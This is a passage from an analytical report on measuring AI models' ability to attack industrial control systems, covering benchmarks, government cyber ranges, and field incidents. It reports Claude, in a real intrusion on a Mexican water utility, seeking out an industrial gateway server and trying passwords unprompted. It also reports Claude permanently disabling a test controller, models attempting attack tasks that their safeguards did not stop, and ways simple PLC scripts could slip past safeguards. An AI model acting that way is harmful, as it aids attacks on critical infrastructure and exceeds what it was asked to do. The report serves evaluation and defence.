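The paper's headline score of 86.4% seems to combine runs with and without CritLayer. Keppler and colleagues describe it as an average of three runs and don't say how many used CritLayer, but the numbers fit two runs without it and one with it. That mix would give 86.7% for GPT-5.1 (published as 86.4%), 76.3% for Qwen3.5 (published as 76.6%) and 43.0% for GPT-5 nano (published as 43.3%).

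The traffic scores are consistent with this reading. With CritLayer, the five models' scores correspond to 28, 26, 26, 25 and 10 tasks out of 30, as they would if each model had tried each task once. If so, one live task is worth almost five points in the right-hand scores. The improvement on the live tasks is much too large to be chance, but Qwen3.5's drop from 90.0% to 86.7% on recorded traffic is a difference of one task and is probably noise.

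The paper also gives overall scores for all the models, 77.8% with the tools and 58.1% without. Averaging the last column of the table gives higher figures, 83.4% and 65.3%. Leaving out the configuration files and averaging the other 51 tasks gives exactly the published scores, so the researchers probably calculated them that way.

Someone estimating the danger from a well-prepared attacker should use 95.1% overall, or 98.1% for the live device. The 86.4% figure measures neither GPT-5.1's performance alone nor its performance with good tools.

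### How far the substation results reach

CritBench does not test whether a model can break into an industrial system. In the live tasks, the model starts with a connection to the device and knows its address. The device is a simulation built on open-source software, so it can't reproduce the quirks of a manufacturer's own firmware. No electricity flows through it, and a successful task shows only that a value in the software changed.

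IEC 61850 is a specialised but public standard, used by many manufacturers and implemented in free software. The results are therefore better evidence about obscure public standards than about protocols that only one vendor understands.

All five models are also out of date. With CritLayer, GPT-5.1 scored so close to the maximum on the live tasks that this version of the test could hardly distinguish between today's models. The version without tools leaves more room for improvement, and testing GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on it would show whether newer models still need the tools.

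GPT-5.1 typically took 25 seconds and cost three cents per task, so one pass of such a test through all 81 tasks would cost about $2.40. The researchers have published the code. Cost may keep developers from testing on physical controllers, but it doesn't justify leaving out a simulated substation.

### A contest with human teams

One industrial test includes human competitors. In October 2025, more than 1,000 teams entered a 48-hour capture-the-flag contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues entered an AI agent called CAI. Their paper, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and came sixth, while the top three teams solved 33. CAI led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours, and the researchers stopped it after 24 hours.

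The challenges involved analysing malicious programs, event logs, recorded industrial traffic and other evidence. This is mostly work that investigators do after an attack, though attackers also need to read traffic and take programs apart. The challenges resemble CritBench's first two types of task more than its tasks on a live device.

The result is impressive for 2025, but people fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it a few hints of their own. The researchers also accepted every hint the organisers offered, and their published scores leave out the penalties for doing so. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and they emphasise that it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five teams, though the fastest human team got there only ten minutes after CAI.

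The contest shows that an agent can compete with skilled people on industrial puzzles. To measure uplift, the organisers would have had to give CAI to some teams chosen at random.

### Knowing, planning and acting

CritBench's tests go no further than a change in the device's software. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected four commercial PLCs to simulated physical processes and counted a run as successful only if the model brought the process into a specified harmful state and kept it there. Together, five models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%), and the best, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 38 of 48 (79.2%).

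Communication was again a large part of the difficulty. In 98 runs, the model never read any valid data from the controller. The researchers also ran the same processes on a software controller with one common protocol. Every run there got past the communication stage, compared with 57% on the physical controllers. After that stage, the success rates were similar, at 50% and 55%, so holding a process in the intended state is a separate obstacle from communication. In a set of matched runs, letting the model see more of what the process was doing raised the success rate after the communication stage from 44% to 64%.

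The table compares the designs. "Best result" means the best model's score, and the scores aren't comparable with one another.

| Test | What the model does | What decides success | Best result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCertBench, IEC 62443 | Answers 53 exam questions | Answer key | 81% | Any practical task |
| Frenos study | Writes an attack plan | Not disclosed | About 90% | Carrying out the plan |
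| Dragos contest | Analyses files and recordings | Hidden answers | 32 of 34 challenges | Live equipment |
| CritBench, live tasks | Acts on a simulated device | Mainly the device's internal state | 98.1% with tools | The break-in and any physical process |
| PLCBench | Acts on a real controller | A record of the simulated process | 79.2% | The break-in, real machinery and operators |

A model may do well on practical industrial security tasks even if it does poorly on tests of knowledge or planning. GPT-5 was among the models that fell short of the pass mark on IEC 62443, yet GPT-5.1, its close successor, scored 98.1% on CritBench's live tasks when it had suitable tools. The tools supplied much of the detail the model would otherwise have had to know. A developer that used an exam as a first filter, and skipped the practical tests for any model that failed, could therefore miss a capable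 model.

Planning scores can also overstate what a model can do. A good plan shows that a model can identify a route to the objective, which may be the most useful help for a human attacker with the right skills. An attacker without those skills also needs the model to carry out the plan. In PLCBench, 62 runs changed something in the controller that was relevant to the process but did not reach the final objective. A test that stopped at the plan, or at the first successful change, would have counted many of these runs as successes.

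Of the three formats, live tests are the most informative about what a model could do unaided, but the two in the table begin after the attacker has reached the device. Longer exercises can include more of the route to the device. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial system, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and other OT. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in a trial run by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory.

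## Government cyber ranges and testbeds

CritBench and PLCBench both start with the model already able to reach a device. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also requires the model to work its way through ordinary computers, and the whole attack has seven steps. Cooling Tower is the only industrial test described in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

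### Cooling Tower, February to July 2026

AISI usually reports Cooling Tower together with The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to reach a goal by chaining together weaknesses such as outdated software or a reused password.

AISI first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, while earlier models hadn't reliably completed any. No run completed more than three. On The Last Ones, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps.

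Step counts can exaggerate progress. Those 22 steps are 69% of the attack's steps, but the institute estimates that they would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. If Cooling Tower's later steps also take longer, three of its seven steps could be well under half the work.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It didn't finish Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on that range's IT sections, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems, which the exercise never got as far as testing.

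A month later, the institute had a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so a model's name doesn't always identify which version the institute tested.

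Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic reproduced the institute's findings in the system card. An early checkpoint finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts but never finished Cooling Tower, where its best attempts captured three of five flags. The institute drew "no strong conclusion" about the model's ability to attack OT without human help. Progress was measured here in flags rather than the earlier study's steps, so three of five can't be compared directly with three of seven.

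| Date | Model | Cooling Tower | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | Newest models in the first study | 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps on average, 3 at most | Best run 22 of 32 steps |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Not finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, early checkpoint | Not finished; 3 of 5 flags at best | Finished in 8 of 10 attempts |

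The July findings also rank the models by the average number of steps they completed on Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview came first, then Opus 5, with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 behind. The institute didn't publish the averages, so outsiders can't tell how large the gaps are.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on the institute's ranges, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, reports no result on them. The institute may have tested these models without publishing the results, or may not have tested them on Cooling Tower.

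The scores also depend on how many tokens the model may use, which AISI capped at 100 million per attempt. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If the pattern held for another tenfold increase, Opus 4.6 would average about 22, which the first Mythos Preview checkpoint achieved with 100 million. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds that far or that it applies to Cooling Tower, but an attacker who can pay for more tokens than AISI allowed might get further with the same model.

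The ranges are also easier than real networks because they are small, nobody is defending them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The institute has since built Doing Life, a 23-step corporate range with antivirus software on every computer, older protocols switched off, and signed traffic that an intruder can't alter unnoticed. No model had finished it by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22. These defences might be hard to copy in a plant, where a vendor's contract can forbid outside security software and old equipment may depend on old protocols. Results from Doing Life are therefore little evidence of how a model would fare against a defended plant.

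### Reading a failure on a combined exercise

Suppose, to simplify, that a range has an IT part followed by an industrial part. The chance of finishing is then:

P(finish) = P(getting through the IT part) × P(finishing the industrial part, once there)

Suppose one model gets through the IT part 10% of the time and then handles the industrial part 90% of the time, while a second model has the reverse success rates. Both complete the attack 9% of the time, and each has about a 39% chance of failing all ten attempts. If a tester publishes only the number of completed attacks, the results don't distinguish the two models.

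But the two models would pose very different dangers. If a careless owner left a controller reachable from the internet, or an intruder already had access to the plant network, the first model's weak IT skills, which kept its score down, would no longer matter. It would then be nine times as likely to succeed as the second.

Testing the first model also produces very little evidence about its industrial skill. In ten attempts, it would reach the equipment once on average, and there is a 35% chance that it wouldn't reach it at all. Only the attempts that reach the industrial part count as evidence of this skill, and there may be far fewer of them than the total the tester reports. In April, apparently none of Mythos Preview's attempts got that far. The February models may have scored low for the same reason.

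A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because completing the attack is evidence of industrial skill as well as IT skill. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts, so it succeeded in at least 30% of the attempts that reached the industrial part. If only five attempts got that far, it succeeded in 60% of them.

The improvement between April and May is more ambiguous. The newer checkpoint may have been better with industrial equipment, or only better at the IT sections that had stopped its predecessor. In the second case, the earlier model already had the industrial skill in April, but the test did not detect it, and a developer would have been wrong to treat the April failure as reassurance about power stations and factories.

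Testers could avoid this problem by starting some attempts inside the industrial part, or by reporting how many attempts reached each stage, as PLCBench does. The IT part is also harder in some networks than in others. Townsend reports that AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory went from a compromise at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

### What ten attempts can show

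Even if a range separated the two skills perfectly, luck would still affect the results. A model that finishes Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If a model has a true rate *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is:

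P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten attempts succeed. For three successes, the lower end of the interval is about 7%, the rate at which a model would get three *or more* only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which it would get three *or fewer* only 2.5% of the time.

The calculation for a model that never succeeds is simple enough to do by hand. The chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives:

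p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

So ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with any true success rate from zero to about 31%. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten in about one of every nine such tests.

| Result | An example | True rates that fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | A model that never finishes | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, May | 7% to 65% |
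| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 26% to 88% |
| 8 of 10 | Opus 5 on The Last Ones | 44% to 97% |
| 30 of 100 | A larger test, for comparison | 21% to 40% |

The institute's findings don't include the number of attempts Opus 5 made at Cooling Tower. If it made ten, a success rate between 7% and 31% would be consistent with both Mythos Preview's three successes and Opus 5's none. If the two models were equally good and the three successes fell at random among their 20 attempts, all three would go to the same model about 21% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this range. Its higher average number of steps adds some support, but how much depends on figures the institute hasn't published.

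The same caution applies to progress over time. Mythos Preview went from three successes to six on The Last Ones between April and May, and AISI cites the newer checkpoint as an example of a notable capability jump. Capability may well have jumped, especially since the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower. But two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them in 20 attempts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time, so the change on The Last Ones alone is weak evidence of a jump.

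More attempts would help, but to show with the same confidence that a model's true success rate is below 5%, testers would need 72 attempts without a success. At 100 million tokens each, that could take 7.2 billion tokens. On a long cyber range, recording partial progress is probably a better use of money, because measuring how far each attempt gets provides more information than recording only whether it succeeded.

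The width of these intervals matters because a model that did not finish in ten attempts may still be able to, and an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. With a 7% chance at each of ten similar, undefended plants, a model would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, since real plants differ from one another and some would notice the attempts.

These intervals cover only random variation between attempts on one range, with one scaffold and one budget. They do not account for the fact that Cooling Tower may be easier or harder than a typical industrial network. A thousand attempts would give a very precise success rate for Cooling Tower but would not show whether that rate applies to other plants.

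### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A result on industrial systems would have been especially useful because Moonshot planned to make the model open-weight, and the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor what people do with it or withdraw it later.

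*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only The Last Ones and ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. UK AISI and CAISI attribute this selection to how the model was hosted and give no other reason for leaving out other tests.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading US models on both tests. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the range in one of ten attempts. The confidence interval for that success rate extends from well below 1% to about 45%. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

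The assessment also charts Kimi K3's estimated overall cyber capability. The estimates for other models combine many tasks from several areas, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge this and give its estimate a wider margin of error. A reader who saw only the chart could still mistake a result about one part of a web browser for a judgement on hacking in general, including attacks on industrial targets.

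Kimi K3's performance on Cooling Tower can only be guessed from other results. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps on The Last Ones, close to Kimi K3's 17. The newest models in the institute's first study, which date from the same period as Opus 4.6, averaged between one and two steps on Cooling Tower, so Kimi K3 might do about as well. But Opus 5 finished The Last Ones more often than Mythos Preview did and then failed on the industrial range, so the guess could easily be too high or too low.

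### A model water plant

In summer 2025, before Mythos Preview or Opus 5 existed, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used a Claude model to attack a replica of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the exercise, which was meant to help defenders. The replica is both physical and digital, and PNNL runs it for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

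The task was adversary emulation, in which security staff re-enact a particular attack, or the habits of a particular group of attackers, to see which defences fail and which alarms don't go off. They then fix the problems and repeat the attack to check the fixes. Each round takes skilled people a long time, which limits how often anyone does it.

PNNL researchers built a scaffold that let Claude Sonnet 4 turn plain-English instructions into a chain of actions on the plant's network. The scaffold included ready-made tools for some of those actions. PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours with this system instead of several weeks.

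In one run, a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed. Claude recognised this from the error report and switched to another known technique. Anthropic presents this as resourcefulness, and it suggests that the model could do more than follow a script. But the example concerns Windows, and Anthropic gives no comparable example of Claude solving a problem with a controller or the treatment process, so its account doesn't show how much of the work depended on industrial skill.

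The three-hour figure is the laboratory's own estimate, and no second team did the same job by hand for comparison. Anthropic also does not state how long the scaffold took to build. If, for example, building it took 500 hours and a manual reconstruction takes 120, the first four attacks would take longer in total with Claude than without it, and the system would save time overall only from the fifth. A laboratory that repeats such exercises for years would benefit from this, but an attacker with a single target would gain less, unless somebody else had already written the tools.

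Uplift is the increase in the chance of success, which is different from time saved. PNNL's specialists could already reconstruct attacks without Claude in several weeks, so with that much time their chance of success was presumably high either way and the uplift close to zero. If they had only one afternoon, their chance without Claude would be tiny and the uplift could be very large. An uplift figure therefore means little without a time limit. The exercise also provides no evidence about beginners, who might have failed with or without Claude.

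Sonnet 4 is far behind today's models, and PNNL's exercise with it took place months before the February 2026 models averaged little more than one step on Cooling Tower. The two results don't conflict, because PNNL's model had purpose-built tools and experts who told it which attack to re-enact, while models on the institute's range had to work out what to do themselves. CritBench found a similarly large benefit from tools that suited the task.

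Anthropic concludes that neither it nor PNNL could have done the work alone. Anthropic had the model, and PNNL had the plant and the people who understood it. Anthropic has an interest in promoting such partnerships, but the point is sound, since a realistic water plant requires equipment and expertise that government laboratories already have.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds for AI in the energy sector with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their stated purposes are similar, but only one, Stormbreaker, tests what a model could do to an industrial system.

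Mjölnir came first, in April 2026. According to the department's cybersecurity office (CESER, 2026), a utility or supplier uploads an AI model that helps with grid planning or operations, and the testbed attacks it. The tests measure how easily an attacker could make the model behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it works when something has failed. A utility can then compare two products before relying on either. Mjölnir tests the model as a target of attacks, so a good score is not evidence about whether the same model could help someone attack a substation.

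Stormbreaker followed in July and extends Mjölnir to large language models and agents working in power systems and other OT. Operators can use it to find out how well an AI system performs defensive tasks and how an adversary could use such a system. The U.S. Department of Energy argues that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model, although the outcome also depends on the system's instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on special skills, the available tools and the target environment.

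The first of Stormbreaker's two methods, *configuration transfer*, deals with this by varying one or more of these components under controlled conditions. If a tester switches to a newer model with better tools and the score rises by 30 points, either change could be responsible. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would separate the two effects. The same method could have helped with Cooling Tower, by moving only the starting point past the IT sections while keeping the model and tools the same.

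Changing one component at a time also keeps the number of tests manageable. Six components with three options each have 729 possible combinations, but a tester who starts from one standard arrangement and changes a single component each time needs only 13 tests. The drawback is that some components may matter only together, for instance if a tool is useless without instructions. Testers who suspect this have to vary both at once, which Stormbreaker also allows.

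The second method, *limit discovery*, makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. A tester might begin with a full description of a simulated substation, then withhold parts of it, then add defences. This can find the level at which each model starts to struggle, whereas a fixed test may be too hard or too easy. On Cooling Tower, most models failed and their scores were hard to tell apart, while the best CritBench score on live tasks was close to the maximum.

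Luck can distort this method too. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success at each of five levels and gets one attempt per level. It will pass all five only 33% of the time, so the tester would report a limit that is too low about two times in three. If the model got three attempts per level and needed only one success to move on, it would pass all five 96% of the time. Testers also have to know which scenarios are harder for a model, and Irregular's difficulty ratings predicted GPT-6 Astra's performance poorly.

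The department's announcements of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker describe what the testbeds can do but report no results for any model. Interested utilities, grid operators and suppliers can contact the department to arrange a demonstration or work with the testbeds. They may learn a lot about their own systems, but a utility that finds an AI model can disrupt its equipment has a strong reason to keep the result private.

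## Trials on real devices and attacks seen in the field

Utilities may keep what they learn from Stormbreaker to themselves, but security companies and government agencies have published some evidence about real controllers and attacks. Attackers were using AI models to look for industrial systems by January 2026, but it is much harder to establish how much the models helped.

### Adapting an attack to a second controller

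In September 2026, the security company Forescout published a trial in which a researcher used Claude to adapt an attack that Forescout already had working on one PLC model, made by WAGO, to a similar model. The attack uses a known flaw to run the attacker's code on the controller.

Claude had the working attack, the second controller and its firmware, but not the source code or a debugger (a tool that shows what a program is doing while it runs). Its position was closer to an outsider's than GPT-6 Astra's was in OpenAI's expert-led trials, where Astra had the source code of both targets.

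Claude crashed the controller fairly early. Getting the controller to run code of Claude's choosing took much longer, because Claude pursued false leads and several sessions reached the model's context limit. The researcher steered Claude away from dead ends, supplied parts of the firmware analysis, and switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it needed only 12 minutes to go from harmless test code to two versions that made the controller send messages over the network.

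The researcher then asked Claude to extend the attack to allow remote control of the PLC. While testing its code, Claude permanently disabled the device. This would have been a success for an attacker who only wanted to disable the controller, though not for one who wanted lasting, hidden access.

The cost is about $63 an hour, excluding the earlier sessions, the researcher's time and the ruined controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. This is an untested guess, but if it is right, the uplift for that researcher was about zero. A beginner probably wouldn't have gained much either, because they couldn't have made the corrections that Claude needed. Capable hackers who have never worked on a PLC may have the most to gain, but a trial with one expert can't show how they would do.

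The trial also can't show how often the method works. Counted as one success in one attempt, the result is consistent with any true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%, by the same calculation as for Cooling Tower. The trial does show that a model available to the public in 2026 could do most of the technical work of such an attack under expert guidance.

Forescout concludes that this kind of attack is probably less attractive than the alternatives for now because it is difficult and costly and requires expertise. Attackers can often manipulate a controller through the same functions that engineers use, without exploiting a software flaw. In earlier research, the company advised organisations that attacks this advanced should probably not be near the top of their priorities, but it now wants them to reconsider because it expects AI to reduce the effort required.

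One trial can't show a trend, but other tests support that expectation. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox, and GPT-6 Astra rarely failed at reverse engineering, one of the tasks Claude needed help with. A stronger model might still ruin controllers, because without a debugger it would have to learn by trial and error which actions are safe. Repeating the trial with a current model and a less experienced researcher would be an inexpensive way to find out.

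### An attempt on a Mexican water utility

The most detailed account of AI being used in a real attack on an industrial target comes from Dragos, which ran the hacking contest CAI entered. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help with one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

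Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that it examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long and combined 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. Claude revised it during the intrusion as parts of it failed.

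The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial one. Although nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, it identified the server as important, read the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had entered the industrial network.

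The evidence that the attacker used AI is unusually strong here, because investigators had the attacker's own files. There is also some indirect evidence that the attacker might not have noticed that server without Claude. According to Dragos, the attacker had no earlier interest in industrial targets and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. CritBench and PLCBench couldn't measure this kind of help, since both specify the device the model should work on. But it only helped the attacker find a target, not succeed against it. The attacker may also have known more than the files show, since a person who can leave the work to Claude has little reason to display any expertise.

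Dragos estimates that AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, but it gives no measured comparison. Saving that time can raise an attack's chance of success if defenders would otherwise have noticed the intruder first.

The company also says that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. It bases this on the attacks it has investigated, which are better evidence of what attackers have tried than of what models can do. GPT-5.5 did well on PLCBench's real controllers, but an attack that never gets past a login page doesn't test that skill.

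### Malware for desalination plants

ZionSiphon, a malicious program that the security company Darktrace described in April 2026, was meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. The program relies on invented details about the plants' software and reflects little knowledge of desalination. Press reports had said that it needed only a small correction to run, but Dragos replies that it would still fail after the correction, and that a working version would take months of research and probably a break-in at the plant to collect information.

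Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also finds no credible capability in the program. Nozomi, another industrial security company, adds that a plant's pumps can't physically deliver the extreme doses the malware was meant to cause, and that safety interlocks and human operators provide further protection. These limits would still apply if a model wrote flawless code.

DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* agrees that ZionSiphon doesn't work, but treats it as a sign that such tools are becoming easier to make. DomainTools is less certain than Dragos about AI's role, mentioning only possible help with the code, and suggests that the program may have been meant partly to frighten people.

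If a model did write ZionSiphon, its invented details are what we would expect where public documentation is scarce. But the case is weak evidence about current models, because nobody has identified the model or how the author used it. Dragos regularly finds industrial attack tools in malware collections, and many don't work. Attackers have good reason to keep working tools out of those collections, so the samples analysts see may be worse than those they don't see.

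### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A). It describes attackers who search for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States and approach them with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

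The agencies report as fact that the attackers are testing and refining these scripts against particular controller models, and reading and writing data on controllers. They judge that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" in preparation for disrupting critical infrastructure later. In the advisory, they describe disrupted processes, damaged machinery and safety incidents affecting workers only as possible outcomes.

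The advisory reports no confirmed disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing. The agencies list writing to controllers among the observed techniques, but describe writing to them to cause disruption as something the attackers are preparing for. These statements are consistent if the changes so far were tests.

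The agencies don't name the AI models or explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. They may have excellent evidence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't judge it, whereas they partly can in the Monterrey case. The agencies don't name the attackers either. Groups linked to Iran had also targeted Siemens controllers, as Greig (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, but Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* treats the two threats as related but separate.

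The advisory's strongest claim about AI is that it is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. The agencies give no figures, but the claim is plausible because language models are good at turning public documentation into short programs, and the attackers' scripts build on a free software library for communicating with these controllers. CritBench found that models did much better when they had ready-made functions for industrial protocols. But the library also helps human programmers, so some of the reduction in required expertise came before AI.

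The scripts can also retrieve a controller's ladder program. The agencies don't report that the attackers, or their models, interpreted the programs they retrieved. An attacker would need to interpret them to cause a particular physical effect, but public benchmarks barely measure that skill.

These attackers were looking for internet-connected controllers that were easy to attack because they had outdated software or default passwords. A model could help with such attacks while falling far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns hardened systems and new kinds of attack. Safeguards that respond only to advanced exploit work might therefore miss a request for a simple script that reads data from a PLC, especially since engineers have legitimate reasons to ask for one.

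### Attacks that needed little skill

Attackers disrupted American water utilities weeks earlier with much simpler methods. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July 2026 onwards. The attackers reached controllers over the internet and locked the operators out. Reported effects included flooding and loss of water pressure, and at least one organisation found altered controller programs at several sites. The attacks also led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation (CISA, 2026).

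Neither notice mentions AI. The attackers may have used it, but nothing the agencies described required it.

The scale of these attacks is somewhat uncertain. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted systems, and one utility can own several. CISA also said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with flooding and boil-water notices unless CISA reserves "significant" for larger or longer failures.

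Similar attacks had begun earlier in the year. In April, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that groups linked to Iran had disrupted controllers in several sectors, again through internet-connected devices.

Security specialists disagree about how much AI changes attacks on industrial systems. Alspach (2026) interviewed several of them in November for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the security company Finite State, said that much of what he had seen in industrial attacks "does not require anything particularly novel". He thinks AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture went further, arguing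 that someone who knows nothing about OT can do very dangerous things there with a model's guidance.

These views are compatible if they concern different targets. An attacker without AI is already likely to succeed against an exposed controller with no password, so AI can improve the odds only a little, though a model could still help one attacker reach many more controllers. Without AI, an attacker is unlikely to succeed against a protected plant with unusual equipment, where expertise matters much more. None of the field reports above describes a confirmed AI-assisted success against such a plant.

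Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security gave Alspach a reason to expect more attacks on rare equipment. He said a hacker once had little incentive to study a system with only 12 copies in the world, but the work might now cost "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". That may be realistic for finding and summarising a manual. The final stage of Forescout's trial cost nearly 180 times as much and took more than eight hours with an expert's help, even though Forescout began with an attack that already worked on a similar device. CritBench's tasks cost only a few cents each. Some work on obscure systems has clearly become cheaper, but costs vary too much between tasks for a single price for "an attack on OT" to be meaningful.

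Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which tested models on planning industrial attacks, told Greig that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time. The specialists in both articles work for companies that sell security products or advice, so they have some financial interest in describing the threat as growing. McConnell's more modest claim fits the published incidents best.

### The missing comparison in field reports

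Investigators can't measure uplift from a field report alone, because it shows what attackers did with a model but not what the same attackers would have achieved without it.

Suppose 100 similar attackers use AI against industrial controllers and 40 break in. If 35 of the 100 would have broken in with older tools, the uplift from AI is five percentage points. If only five would have, the uplift is 35 points. Investigators would find the same 40 intrusions and the same AI-written scripts in both cases. They would probably hear little about the 60 failures, so they might not know the success rate with AI either.

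They can also miss the model's involvement. Gambit Security had the Monterrey attacker's files, but a technician who finds a controller with a changed password can't tell whether the idea came from a person or a model. Counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore depend partly on what attackers leave behind, and could rise just because investigators have become better at recognising AI-written code.

The cases described here all involve industrial equipment, so they are not evidence for or against AI-assisted attacks on mainframes or SAP systems. Such attacks could also be harder for outsiders to detect, because a bank that discovers an altered payment may be able to correct it without public notice, whereas a water company whose water may be unsafe has to tell its customers to boil it.

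AI developers could get closer to a real comparison than incident responders can, at least for models that run on the developers' servers. If a record of the conversation showed that an attacker began by asking what a PLC is, then failed at each step until the model corrected the mistake, that would be good evidence that the attacker depended on the model. If the attacker supplied a nearly finished script and asked for help with one error, the model probably saved an hour or two. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer would have no record to examine.

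## Can skill on untested systems be inferred?

Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a model would be on a mainframe, an SAP installation or most industrial equipment usually has to infer it from results on other systems. A developer could defend this practice with a short argument:

1. Models' abilities rise together, so a model that is good at hacking browsers and Linux is probably about as good at hacking anything else.
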